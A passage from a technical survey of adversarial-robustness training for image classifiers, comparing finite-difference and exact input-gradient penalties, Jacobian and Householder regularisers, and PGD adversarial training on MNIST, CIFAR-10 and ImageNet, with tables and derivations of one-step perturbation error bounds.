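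| q at h = 0.01 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| q at h = 0.1 | 2 | 0 |
| G at radius 0.1 | 3 | 3 |

With c = 20, a longer step moves the estimate away from the clean-input gradient norm and towards G, so the penalty also covers some of the steep part of the loss. With c = −20, a longer step lowers the estimate, which reaches zero at h = 0.1 because the loss has risen and fallen back to its starting value.

The Taylor expansion fails in a ReLU network when the segment from x to x + hd crosses a kink, but the quotient q is still the average slope of the loss along that segment. No slope on the segment can exceed G(x, h), the largest gradient norm in the ball of radius h. Therefore |q| is also at most G(x, h), and a finite difference, like an attack, can only underestimate the worst case.

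Finlay and Oberman regard the error as an advantage. They bound it by ω(h)/h, where ω is the linearisation error in their Proposition 2.2, and argue that penalising q therefore also reduces ω. In a poster, they make the argument in terms of curvature, which the penalty should reduce implicitly. The argument holds only for losses that bend upwards. ω includes only upward errors, so it does not limit how far q can fall below the gradient norm. For c = −20, ω is zero, but q is too low by 1 at h = 0.1.

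As long as q is positive, lowering the curvature dᵀHd reduces q², and therefore the penalty, even when the curvature is already negative. This continues until the curvature reaches −2‖g‖₂/h, where q is zero although the gradient at x is not. For a gradient norm of 1, the required curvature is −20 at h = 0.1 and −200 at h = 0.01, so a short step makes this outcome harder to reach.

A short step also weakens the useful implicit penalty on curvature. If the margin-based loss of Finlay and Oberman's ordinary CIFAR-10 network were quadratic, its ω(0.5) of 1.80 would mean a curvature of about 14. At h = 0.01, this curvature adds only 0.07 to q, or about 2% of the average gradient norm. The estimate is rough because curvature varies from place to place, but it suggests that the penalty was weak at the step they used. Taking differences of gradients instead of losses measures curvature directly.

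Rounding limits how small h can be. Near a loss of 1, single-precision numbers are about 10⁻⁷ apart. If the gradient norm is 0.35, a step of 0.01 changes the loss by 0.0035, which the computer can represent accurately. A step of 10⁻⁶ changes the loss by only three or four times that spacing.

### One-step adversarial training as a gradient penalty

Setting h to the full attack radius ε and rearranging the definition of q gives

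ℓ(x + εd) = ℓ(x) + ε·(ℓ(x + εd) − ℓ(x))/ε = ℓ(x) + εq

The left side is the loss that one-step adversarial training minimises for ℓ2 perturbations, and the right side is the clean loss plus a finite-difference penalty on the gradient norm, with strength ε. The equality is exact for any loss. FGSM training satisfies the same identity with sign(g) in place of d, and the finite-difference quotient then approximates ‖g‖₁.

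FGSM training therefore closely resembles Finlay and Oberman's method, except that it steps the whole radius instead of a much shorter distance and does not square the quotient. In the quadratic example with c = −20, the long step misses the rise in the loss altogether. One-step training favors any weight change that curves the loss this way, which matters in catastrophic overfitting.

Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, had already found this link by working with weight gradients. Their method, DataGrad, starts from a general penalty R(g) on the input gradient. By the chain rule, the weight gradient of R(g) is the rate at which ∇θℓ changes as the input moves in the direction y = ∇R(g). DataGrad estimates that rate from two points:

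∇θR(g) ≈ [ ∇θℓ(x + hy) − ∇θℓ(x) ]/h

For the penalty ‖g‖₁, y is sign(g), so x + hy is an FGSM example. Adding λ times this estimate to the ordinary weight gradient gives

(1 − λ/h)·∇θℓ(x) + (λ/h)·∇θℓ(x + h·sign(g))

With λ = h, the clean term disappears and the update is pure FGSM training at radius h. With λ = h/2, the update weights the clean and adversarial losses equally, as in the training that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed. If λ is larger than h, the clean loss gets a negative weight. Ororbia and colleagues conclude that these earlier methods were optimising a gradient penalty. That holds for small h, but at a step as large as a real attack, the methods optimise the finite difference, which can be far from the gradient norm.

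For the penalty ‖g‖₂², y is 2g, and DataGrad does not normalise it. The step therefore has length 2h‖g‖₂ and is shorter for examples with smaller gradients, whereas Finlay and Oberman's step has the same length for every example. But the multiplier λ/h is the same for all examples, so DataGrad needs only two forward and two backward passes.

Ororbia and colleagues tested DataGrad on MNIST, using networks with three hidden layers of 784 units. When they attacked each network with its own FGSM examples at radius 0.1, accuracy was 10.83% without regularisation, 30.05% with an ℓ1 penalty on the weights and 83.74% with the ℓ1 form of DataGrad. Accuracy on clean images also rose, from 97.99% to 98.83%. On adversarial examples made from the unregularised network at the same radius, accuracy was 94.27% with the ℓ1 form but only 19.84% with the best ℓ2 version. The attacks took a single step, the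 same kind that the ℓ1 form uses in training, so the results do not establish robustness to PGD.

In *Gradient regularization in discriminative and generative models*, Varga (2017) pointed out that Ororbia and colleagues had defined an exact gradient penalty but implemented only the approximation. Varga programmed the exact version in a few lines, since modern libraries can differentiate a gradient automatically. With 2,000 MNIST training images, the exact penalty raised clean accuracy from 97.15% to 97.93%.

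### Finlay and Oberman's experiments

Finlay and Oberman trained a 34-layer ResNeXt on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. They set h to 0.01 and λ to 0.1 or 1, and attacked 1,000 randomly chosen images from each dataset.

They guarded against gradient masking by running four attacks on each image and keeping the smallest perturbation that succeeded. The attacks were PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, the Boundary attack (which needs no gradients) and LogBarrier (which searches beyond the immediate neighbourhood of the image). PGD found the closest adversarial image for most images, but one of the other attacks did for a significant share of them. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ℓ∞ attacks, as percentages of images misclassified.

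| Training method | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.36 | 70.82 | 98.94 | 2.06 |
| PGD-7, radius 2/255 | 6.17 | 16.80 | 53.90 | 10.82 |
| PGD-7, radius 8/255 | 16.33 | 22.86 | 46.02 | 12.10 |
| Finite-difference ℓ1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.45 | 24.92 | 70.41 | 5.22 |
| Finite-difference ℓ1 penalty, λ = 1 | 9.02 | 18.47 | 58.69 | 5.15 |

At 8/255, the network trained with the stronger penalty misclassified 58.69% of images after 5.15 hours of training, while the best network, trained with PGD-7 at that radius, misclassified 46.02% after 12.10 hours. This gap of 12.67 percentage points does not support Finlay and Oberman's statement that adversarial training was better by about 5 points at both radii. Their table shows a gap of about 5 points at 8/255 only against the network trained at 2/255.

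The penalty did better at the smaller radius. At 2/255, its error was 1.67 points higher than the best PGD-trained network's, a difference that could be due to chance with 1,000 images. Its error was lower than that of the network trained at 8/255, both at 2/255 and on clean images. The poster also reports the average size of the smallest successful ℓ∞ perturbation. This was about 1.7/255 for the ordinary network, 8.5/255 with the stronger penalty and 10.4/255 after PGD-7 training at 8/255.

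Training with the penalty took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, as expected from its five passes. PGD-7 took 5.3 to 5.9 times as long as ordinary training, less than the eight times expected from its pass count. Training with the penalty therefore took roughly half as long as training with PGD-7.

For ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, Finlay and Oberman penalised the gradient's ℓ2 norm instead. With λ = 1, the average successful perturbation had size 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the network trained with PGD-7 at 8/255. This comparison favours the penalty because the PGD network was trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. The penalty raised clean error to 20.31%, compared with 16.33% for the PGD-trained network.

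On ImageNet, they used only the ℓ2 penalty. The errors below are top-5 errors, meaning a prediction is wrong if the correct class is not among the five highest-scoring classes.

| Training method | Clean error | ℓ∞ error at 2/255 | ℓ∞ error at 8/255 | Mean ℓ2 distance of attacks | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.94 | 90.21 | 98.94 | 0.55 | 20.30 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 7.66 | 70.56 | 97.53 | 1.14 | 32.60 |
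| Penalty, λ = 1 | 10.26 | 52.79 | 95.93 | 1.75 | 33.87 |

On four consumer graphics cards, training with the stronger penalty took about 1.7 times as long as ordinary training. It tripled the average size of a successful ℓ2 perturbation but gave almost no protection at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Finlay and Oberman did not train an ImageNet network with multi-step PGD, because it would have taken too long, so their results show that the method runs at that scale but not how much robustness it loses compared with PGD training.

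Two further measurements bear on whether the robustness was real. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, which gives a guarantee for this averaged classifier that doesn't depend on any attack. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the guarantee left 63% of CIFAR-10 images uncovered for the network with the stronger ℓ2 penalty, 92% for the ordinary network and 57% for a network that Cohen and colleagues had trained for smoothing. The penalised network was also about as flat as the one trained with PGD-7 at 8/255, with an average gradient norm of 0.35 compared with 0.40, and an ω(0.5) of 0.02 for both.

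The low ω is consistent with Finlay and Oberman's argument that finite differences also control the linearisation error. But they report no network trained with the exact penalty, so the gradient penalty itself may have caused most of the flattening. Their tests also predate AutoAttack.

### Random projections of the Jacobian

Another group of methods keeps double backpropagation but runs it less often. These methods penalise the Jacobian J, the matrix whose rows are the input gradients of each class score. The cross-entropy gradient is a weighted sum of those rows, and its ℓ2 norm is at most √2 times ‖J‖, where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared entries of J. The loss gradient is therefore small whenever the Jacobian is small, but it can also be small when the Jacobian is large. For example, multiplying all the scores by 100 can make the loss gradient vanish, but it also multiplies the Jacobian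 by 100. Penalising the Jacobian therefore protects against the failure of defensive distillation.

Computing ‖J‖² exactly takes a separate backward pass for each of the C classes, and training on it repeats double backpropagation C times. Etmann found a way to share work between the classes in ReLU networks, which saves up to about a third of it, but the amount of work still grows with C.

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, remove the dependence on C by sampling. They draw a random unit vector u with one entry per class and use the identity

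‖J‖² = C × the average of ‖uᵀJ‖² over all u

Each uᵀJ is the input gradient of the scalar u·z, where z is the vector of scores, so one double backpropagation gives an unbiased estimate. For one image and ten classes, the standard deviation of this estimate can be as much as 1.2 times the true value, but averaging over a batch of 100 images reduces that to about 0.12 times.

Hoffman and colleagues found almost no difference on MNIST between training with one random vector and training with the exact penalty. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had reported the same for clean accuracy. Training with one random vector took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training for a small MNIST network and up to about twice as long for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10.

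The penalty reduced ‖J‖ from 32.9 to 1.1 on MNIST without lowering accuracy. On a small CIFAR-10 network it reduced ‖J‖ from 115.1 to 4.0, while accuracy fell from 76.8% to 75.4%. Hoffman and colleagues also report that on MNIST the penalty alone gave more robustness than adversarial training. But their adversarial training was weak because it used FGSM examples with a radius of at most 0.01, while the PGD attack in the test could change each pixel by up to 32/255 (about 0.125).

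### Low-rank Householder expansions

All the methods so far compute at least one derivative with respect to the input. In August 2026, Johnson and Rim proposed a penalty that needs none. It uses the fact that, for any particular vector z, a ReLU layer acts like a simple matrix:

ReLU(z) = (I − wwᵀ)z

where I is the identity matrix and w is the unit vector along z − |z|. For z = (3, −4), |z| is (3, 4), so w is (0, −1), and the formula gives (3, 0), as it should. The matrix I − 2wwᵀ, which turns z into |z|, is a Householder reflection, and this gives the method its name.

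Applying the formula at every layer and multiplying out splits an L-layer network into two parts. One part is the network with all its ReLUs removed, which is the same for every input. The other depends on the input but has rank at most L − 1, so it responds to only a few input directions. Johnson and Rim hypothesize that small adversarial perturbations work mainly through those directions.

The test used an MNIST network for which the expansion gives seven directions in a space of 784 pixels. AutoAttack fooled the network on 28.01% of images at a relative ℓ2 radius of 0.1, meaning the perturbation's ℓ2 norm is one tenth of the image's. Removing the seven directions from the perturbations lowered the success rate to 9.20%, while removing seven random directions lowered it only to about 25.4%.

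For training, Johnson and Rim take the change that each ReLU layer makes, ReLU(z) − z, and pass it through the remaining layers with their ReLUs removed. This gives one vector of score changes per layer. The penalty adds a random multiple of each vector to the model's scores and grows if the prediction moves away from the original. It measures how strongly the network amplifies the effect of its own ReLUs, so it does not estimate the loss gradient, and it does not use the correct label.

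An epoch, or one pass over the training data, took 12.7 seconds. PGD-40 training took 110.5 seconds, and ordinary training about 5.4. The new penalty therefore cost the same as about 2.8 PGD steps, which is more than one-step training. Accuracy under AutoAttack was as follows:

| Relative ℓ2 radius | Ordinary | Householder penalty | PGD-3 | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
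| 0.02 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
| 0.15 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

Johnson and Rim emphasise that their method matches PGD-3 training up to a radius of 0.02. At that radius even the ordinary network loses less than one percentage point of accuracy, so there is little robustness to gain. At larger radii, the penalty recovers much of the lost accuracy but falls steadily further behind PGD training. They attribute this to the expansion, which is accurate only near the clean input, before a perturbation switches many units on or off. The gap is wider under ℓ∞ attacks. At a radius of 0.15, the penalty gives 12.57% accuracy, while PGD-40 training gives 47.76%. Johnson and Rim tested the method only on MNIST and do not claim it will work on larger images.

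## Penalising the gradient only at clean inputs

The finite-difference and Householder penalties both act close to the clean input x, and they fall further behind PGD training as the attack radius grows. An exact gradient penalty removes the finite-difference error but still depends only on the gradient at x. Whether it can make a network robust depends on how closely the norm of that gradient is linked to the worst-case loss.

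Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, argue that a small input gradient is a necessary condition for robustness, because a function's derivative measures how much small perturbations change it. The argument is exact for infinitesimal perturbations, but at a finite radius it also requires a limit on curvature.

### How far robustness forces the gradient down

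Let r be the largest rise in the loss within the perturbation ball, and let K be the largest size of the Hessian there, as before. Moving a distance t from x in the best linear direction raises the loss by at least t‖g‖\* − ½t²K. No such rise can exceed r, so taking t = ε gives

‖g‖\* ≤ r/ε + ½εK

If r is below ½ε²K, the shorter step t = ‖g‖\*/K gives a tighter bound:

‖g‖\* ≤ √(2Kr)

In the quadratic example with c = −20 and ε = 0.1, the loss rises by at most 0.025 and K is 20. The first bound is 1.25 and the second is 1, which equals the gradient norm at the clean input.

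A small rise in the loss therefore implies a small gradient only where the curvature is limited. The function 0.01·sin(1000v) has a slope of 10 at v = 0 but never rises above 0.01, because its curvature reaches 10,000. A ReLU network can approximate this function with short linear pieces, even though its Hessian is zero on each piece. Only downward curvature can keep the rise small when the slope is steep, so for a convex loss the bound on the gradient is r/ε.

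A robust classifier can also have steep scores because it is confident. Suppose a two-class model has linear scores, the correct class leads by m points, and the gradient of that lead has dual norm s. An attack of size ε can reduce the lead by εs, so the prediction is safe as long as s is below m/ε. The cross-entropy gradient norm is s/(1 + eᵐ), which shrinks quickly as the lead grows. For ε = 0.1, the largest values compatible with robustness are:

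| Lead m | Gradient norm of the lead | Gradient norm of the cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.33 |

With a lead of 5, the scores can be 50 times as steep as with a lead of 0.1. The limit on the cross-entropy gradient is highest, at about 2.8, when the lead is about 1.3. If the gradient is larger than that, this linear model can't be robust at any level of confidence.

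### Gradient norms of trained networks

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues checked the condition on publicly available ImageNet networks, using 10,000 validation images. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and Swin-B and Swin-L are two sizes of the Swin Transformer, a transformer-based image classifier. The last two columns give the average ℓ1 gradient norm for images that withstood PGD-10 and for those that did not.

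| Network and training | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Mean gradient norm | Images that withstood PGD-10 | Images that did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.00% | 3,013 | 0.03 | 3,021 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 34.96% | 57 | 12 | 87 |
| Swin-B, ordinary | 0.00% | 3,892 | 546 | 3,983 |
| Swin-B, adversarial | 56.16% | 37 | 11 | 76 |
| Swin-L, ordinary | 0.00% | 2,408 | 286 | 2,453 |
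| Swin-L, adversarial | 59.56% | 34 | 7 | 76 |

The adversarially trained networks have average gradient norms 53 to 104 times smaller than those of ordinary networks of the same design. Within each network, the images that withstood the attack also have smaller gradients. Both patterns would be expected if small gradients are necessary for robustness.

The first row also shows that the condition is not sufficient. The ordinary ResNet-50 withstood PGD-10 on 0.25% of the images, where its gradient norm averaged 0.03, but AutoAttack fooled it on all of them. The gradient at those images was too small to guide PGD, as in defensive distillation, even though there were adversarial examples nearby.

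In less extreme cases too, upward curvature can raise the loss around x even when the gradient at x is zero. A clean-input penalty can therefore work only if something else keeps the curvature low, such as the network's architecture or a side effect of training.

### Why the penalty had a poor reputation

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived the penalty ε‖g‖\* for any ℓp norm. But they trained on one-step perturbed inputs instead of computing the penalty, and tested robustness only with Gaussian noise. On MNIST, one network's error under strong noise fell from 2.42% to 1.29%. This is weak evidence of robustness to adversarial attacks, which are far more damaging than noise.

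Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trained with the exact penalty ‖g‖₂² by double backpropagation, on three datasets of small digit and letter images. Their networks resisted one-step adversarial examples made from other networks, often better than FGSM-trained networks did, but seemed vulnerable when the attacker used the gradients of the network under attack. The penalty slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while adversarial training with FGSM nearly tripled it.

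In a pilot study, they also showed 11 people images that an attack had altered until a network classified them as a different digit. For MNIST images made against the penalised network, people agreed with the network's wrong label 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary network. The attack more often had to change the image in a way that a person would notice to fool the penalised network.

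Simon-Gabriel and colleagues were the first to compare the penalty closely with adversarial training. On small CIFAR-10 networks, ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties gave the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as one-step and even PGD-7 training. But the attack radius was only 0.5% of the pixel range (about 1.3/255), which is about a sixth of the usual CIFAR-10 radius, and the first-order approximation is most accurate at small radii.

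Results at larger radii were worse. Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, concluded that penalising gradients helps but is not enough, and combined the penalty with adversarial training. Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference version also did much worse than PGD training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

### Near parity on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues returned to the exact ℓ1 penalty with a modern transformer. They minimised

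0.8·L(x) + 1.2·(ε/σ)·‖g‖₁

with ε = 4/255. The network receives pixel values divided by their standard deviation, σ = 0.225, so ε/σ is the attack radius in the network's own units. If both weights were 1, this would be the linearised worst-case loss at radius ε. The chosen weights put 1.5 times as much emphasis on the gradient, which corresponds to a linearised attack of radius 6/255.

The gradient-penalised network started as a Swin-B already trained on ordinary images and was trained for another 100 epochs, using double backpropagation to differentiate the penalty. The comparison network started from the same kind of checkpoint and was trained with PGD-3 at 4/255, following a published recipe that was then the state of the art. Accuracy at each radius was measured with AutoAttack.

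| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Passes | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2 | 0.75 |
| ℓ1 gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 5 | 1.85 |
| PGD-3 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 8 | 2.94 |

The penalised network was trained without perturbed images, but its robust accuracy at 4/255 was 92% of the PGD-trained network's, and each training batch took 63% as long. The gap in robust accuracy grew from 0.42 percentage points at 1/255 to 4.54 at 4/255, as one would expect if the penalty lacks information about the outer part of the ball. The comparison slightly favours the penalty at the smaller radii, because a PGD network trained specifically for 1/255 might do better there. Under PGD-100, the gap kept widening beyond 4/255 but stayed below ten points at every radius up to 32/255, while the accuracy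 of both networks fell towards zero.

Increasing the weight on the penalty from 1.2 to 1.4, and reducing the weight on the clean loss to match, raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 52.48%. Clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points.

Training with the penalty took 2.5 times as long per batch as ordinary training, the same ratio that Finlay and Oberman measured for finite differences on CIFAR-10. They used different hardware and networks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that exact double backpropagation is no longer much slower than the finite-difference approximation.

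The result was similar on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with an 18-layer ResNet trained for 300 epochs. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 39.60% with the penalty and 42.05% with PGD-3 training. The penalised network was much more accurate on clean images, at 77.74% compared with 69.81%.

### Smooth activations

To find out why earlier penalties had done worse, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues changed only the activation function in a ResNet-50. They replaced its ReLU units with one of two smooth alternatives:

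- GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution
- SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The replacement destroyed the network's accuracy, so they retrained it for three epochs on clean images, and gave the ReLU version the same extra training. They then trained copies of each network for 50 epochs with either the gradient penalty or PGD-3. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack at 4/255.

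| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, AutoAttack | PGD-3, clean | PGD-3, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the gradient penalty but by only one point with PGD-3 training. With either smooth activation, the penalty came within three points of PGD-3.

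The likely cause is that, in a ReLU network, the derivative used to train on the penalty leaves out the effect of units switching on and off. Consider a single unit ReLU(wx + b) that is switched on. Its input gradient is w, so a penalty on |w| has zero derivative with respect to b, even though lowering b far enough would switch the unit off and make the gradient zero. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) derives the same result for a multi-layer ReLU classifier, where a penalty on the gradient of the output score gives no training signal to the biases. With cross-entropy, the biases get some signal because the loss gradient also depends on the class probabilities, but this signal still omits the effect of switching.

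The slope of a GELU or SiLU unit changes gradually with z, so the derivative of the penalty includes the effect of that change. PGD training needs only first derivatives of the loss, so the choice of activation matters much less there.

Averaging over a batch does not solve the problem, although Etmann argues that it smooths out the jumps. The average penalty changes smoothly with b, because the share of inputs that switch the unit on also changes smoothly. But the software averages the derivatives for individual examples, which are all zero. A finite difference avoids part of the problem, because a unit that switches on or off between its two points affects the result.

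Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain the failure more generally. In a ReLU network the penalty is not differentiable, so Taylor's theorem need not hold for it and gradient descent is not guaranteed to reduce it. Their experiment shows that smoothness matters at the penalty strength they used, where the ReLU network could barely classify clean images, but not how robust a ReLU network could become with a weaker penalty. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues successfully trained small ReLU networks, though against a much smaller attack.

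The optimiser matters too. The average ℓ2 gradient norm was 28.7 in the ordinary Swin-B network and 0.31 in the penalised one, so the scale of the penalty changes about a hundredfold during training, mostly near the start. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used AdamW, an adaptive optimiser that divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. They started with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and increased the penalty's weight linearly over the first five epochs. With a non-adaptive optimiser or too high a starting rate, accuracy collapsed even in smooth networks. They suggest this may be another reason earlier work had weak results.

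### Is the robustness real?

A penalty on the gradient at one point invites gradient masking. AutoAttack is a reasonable first test, because three of its four attacks do not follow the cross-entropy gradient that training has suppressed. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also made several further checks on the Swin-B network:

- Adding more attacks to the ensemble lowered accuracy by 0.08 points, and doubling the number of steps from 100 to 200 lowered it by 0.02.
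- PGD-100 left 54% of images correctly classified, only about two points more than AutoAttack. In the masked model that Croce and Hein examined, the corresponding gap was 39 points.
- Adversarial images made from the PGD-trained network left 63.59% correctly classified, so they were weaker than attacks that used the penalised network's own gradients. If those gradients were misleading, the borrowed images would probably have done better.

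The CIFAR-10 results also show little sign of additional masking in the penalised network. Switching from PGD-50 to AutoAttack lowered its accuracy by 7.1 points, compared with 6.8 for the PGD-trained network. These checks make severe masking unlikely, but the network's own designers ran them all and used standard attacks, so an attack built specifically against this penalty might still expose a weakness.

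In the same setting, a Swin-B network trained on one-step FGSM examples with random starting points lost its robustness after epoch 43. At epoch 57 it classified 52% of images correctly under FGSM but only 9.78% under PGD-100. The network trained with the gradient penalty showed no such collapse in 100 epochs.

### Where the remaining gap comes from

At clean inputs, the penalised network and the one trained with PGD-3 both have an average ℓ2 gradient norm of 0.31. The average size of the Hessian is also close, at 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with PGD-3, whereas in the ordinary network it is about a million. Penalising the gradient at a single point therefore also reduced the curvature there, although the penalty does not directly require this.

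The difference appears away from the clean input. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved 1,000 images step by step towards their PGD-5 perturbations and measured the loss surface along the way. The gradient norm grew in both networks, but faster in the penalised one. The penalised network's curvature also rose sharply a short distance from x, and its loss, averaged over random points in the ball, departed from linearity more than twice as much as the PGD-trained network's. They suggest that the penalised network may overfit to the clean inputs, with its loss becoming flat specifically at the points where the gradient is measured in training.

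Penalising the gradient at points other than the clean inputs gave small gains. Ten more epochs of training with the penalty at inputs with added Gaussian noise raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.4 points. Applying the penalty at PGD-3 examples gave 56.49% accuracy, slightly above ordinary PGD-3 training, but that version started from the PGD-trained network and needs the search for adversarial examples that the penalty was meant to avoid.

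The PGD-trained network has large gradients at almost all clean images it misclassifies, while the penalised network has small gradients at many of those it misclassifies. Flattening the loss around a misclassified image cannot improve robust accuracy, so some of the penalty's effect may be wasted.

The direction of the gradient matters as well as its size. In both robust networks, the input gradient is largest along the edges of objects, whereas in the ordinary network it is largest in flat regions. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained another Swin-B network to align the gradients of its class scores with the image's edges, without penalising the size of those gradients. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.02%, well below that of the network trained with the norm penalty but far above the 0% of ordinary training.

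### An exact comparison in a linear model

In a linear model, one can write out exactly what a clean-input penalty omits. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) analyses least-squares regression with Gaussian inputs from a single class. Training runs stochastic gradient descent, using each example once and solving the inner maximisation exactly at each step. The input dimension grows in proportion to the number of examples.

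Let w be the weights and e the prediction error on one example, so that the clean loss is ½e². The worst ℓ2 perturbation of size ε pushes the error further from zero by ε‖w‖, which makes the worst-case loss

½(|e| + ε‖w‖)² = ½e² + ε|e|‖w‖ + ½ε²‖w‖²

The input gradient of the clean loss has norm |e|‖w‖, and the curvature is ‖w‖², so the three terms are the clean loss, the first-order gradient penalty and the curvature term. Penalising the gradient only at clean inputs keeps the first two terms and drops the third. If the model fits an example perfectly, both remaining terms are zero, but an attacker can still raise the loss by ½ε²‖w‖².

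Sabelli compares adversarial training with ridge regression, which penalises the squared size of the weights instead of the input gradient. Let R be the average clean loss and q = ‖w‖/√(2R), the size of the weights relative to the typical error. Adversarial training then behaves almost like ridge regression in which two settings change as training proceeds:

learning rate multiplied by 1 + εq√(2/π)

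ridge strength = (ε² + ε√(2/π)/q) / (1 + εq√(2/π))

For ε = 0.5 and q = 1, the learning rate is 1.4 times its nominal value and the ridge strength is 0.46. If the fit improves until q = 10, the learning-rate multiplier rises to 5.0 and the ridge strength falls to 0.06. Sabelli proves that, over a fixed training time, the clean losses of the two methods differ by at most a constant times ε²(½ − 1/π) ≈ 0.18ε², and so do their squared weight norms. The constant does not depend on the number of dimensions, but the result holds only if the losses and weight norms stay within fixed positive limits. If q settles to a constant, the weights converge to an ordinary ridge solution.

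The numerator of the ridge strength is the sum of ε², from the curvature term, and ε√(2/π)/q, from the gradient penalty. For ε = 0.5, the curvature term supplies 39% of this sum at q = 1 and 86% at q = 10. As the model fits the data better, most of the shrinkage of the weights comes from the curvature term, which a clean-input penalty leaves out.

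## Optimality conditions for the worst perturbation, and when one step satisfies them

A clean-input penalty never constructs a perturbation, whereas an optimality condition describes the worst perturbation directly.

### The fixed-point condition

Let v be the worst perturbation in an ℓ2 ball, and suppose the gradient at x + v is not zero. Then v must lie on the surface of the ball, because from any interior point a small step along the gradient would raise the loss. At the surface, the gradient cannot have a sideways component, since sliding that way would raise the loss, and it cannot point inwards for the same reason. It therefore points straight outwards, along v itself:

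v = ε·∇L(x + v)/‖∇L(x + v)‖₂

We write F(v) for the right-hand side. The worst perturbation is a fixed point of F, meaning that F leaves it unchanged. The first iterate from v = 0 is F(0) = εg/‖g‖₂, the ordinary one-step perturbation. Each further iterate requires one more input gradient, as a PGD step does.

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, derived this condition and worked out when the iteration converges. Let ‖H‖ be the largest size of the Hessian in the ball. (Earlier sections called this K, which from here on has a different meaning.) Their constant is

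K = 2ε‖H‖/‖g‖₂

K/2 limits how much the gradient can change within the ball, as a fraction of its size at x. If K is below 1, applying F to any two perturbations multiplies the distance between them by at most K/(2 − K), which is also below 1. There is then exactly one fixed point v\*, and the iteration converges to it. Comparing v\* with the starting point 0 bounds the one-step error:

‖v\* − F(0)‖₂ ≤ εK/(2 − K)

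Mehouachi and Jabari assume that the loss is convex in the ball, but this assumption is unnecessary when K < 1. In that case, the gradient norm is at least (1 − K/2)‖g‖₂ everywhere in the ball, so the gradient never vanishes and the worst perturbation must satisfy the condition. Only one perturbation satisfies it, so the fixed point is the global maximum.

### A worked case

Suppose g = (1, 0), ε = 0.1, and the Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and 2 in both other entries. The Hessian has size 2, so K = 0.4. A perturbation v raises the loss by v₁ + 2v₁v₂, and the gradient of the loss at v is (1 + 2v₂, 2v₁).

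| Iterate | v | Gradient at x + v | Loss rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| First (one step) | (0.1, 0) | (1, 0.2) | 0.1000 |
| Second | (0.0981, 0.0196) | (1.039, 0.196) | 0.1019 |
| Limit | (0.0983, 0.0186) | (1.037, 0.197) | 0.1019 |

The second iterate moves by about 0.2ε and the third by only 0.01ε. The one-step perturbation is 0.19ε from the worst one, within the bound of 0.25ε, and it raises the loss by 98% of the largest possible amount. The error in the loss is much smaller than the error in the perturbation because moving slightly along the surface near a maximum barely changes the loss.

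A K below 1 is sufficient for one step to be fairly accurate, but not necessary. In logistic regression, for example, one step is exact however large K is. K is hard to compute because it depends on the largest Hessian in the ball. Penalising the gradient alone makes K larger unless the curvature falls faster than the gradient, because the gradient is in the denominator.

That did happen in the gradient-penalised ImageNet network of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. Based on the network's average Hessian and gradient at clean inputs, K is about five times the ℓ2 radius, so it stays below 1 up to a radius of roughly 0.2. But the corners of their ℓ∞ ball of radius 4/255 are at an ℓ2 distance of at least 6 from its centre, far outside the range where K gives a guarantee. Penalties that keep curvature low reduce K directly, while one-step training can collapse if K grows.

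### Sign changes under an ℓ∞ limit

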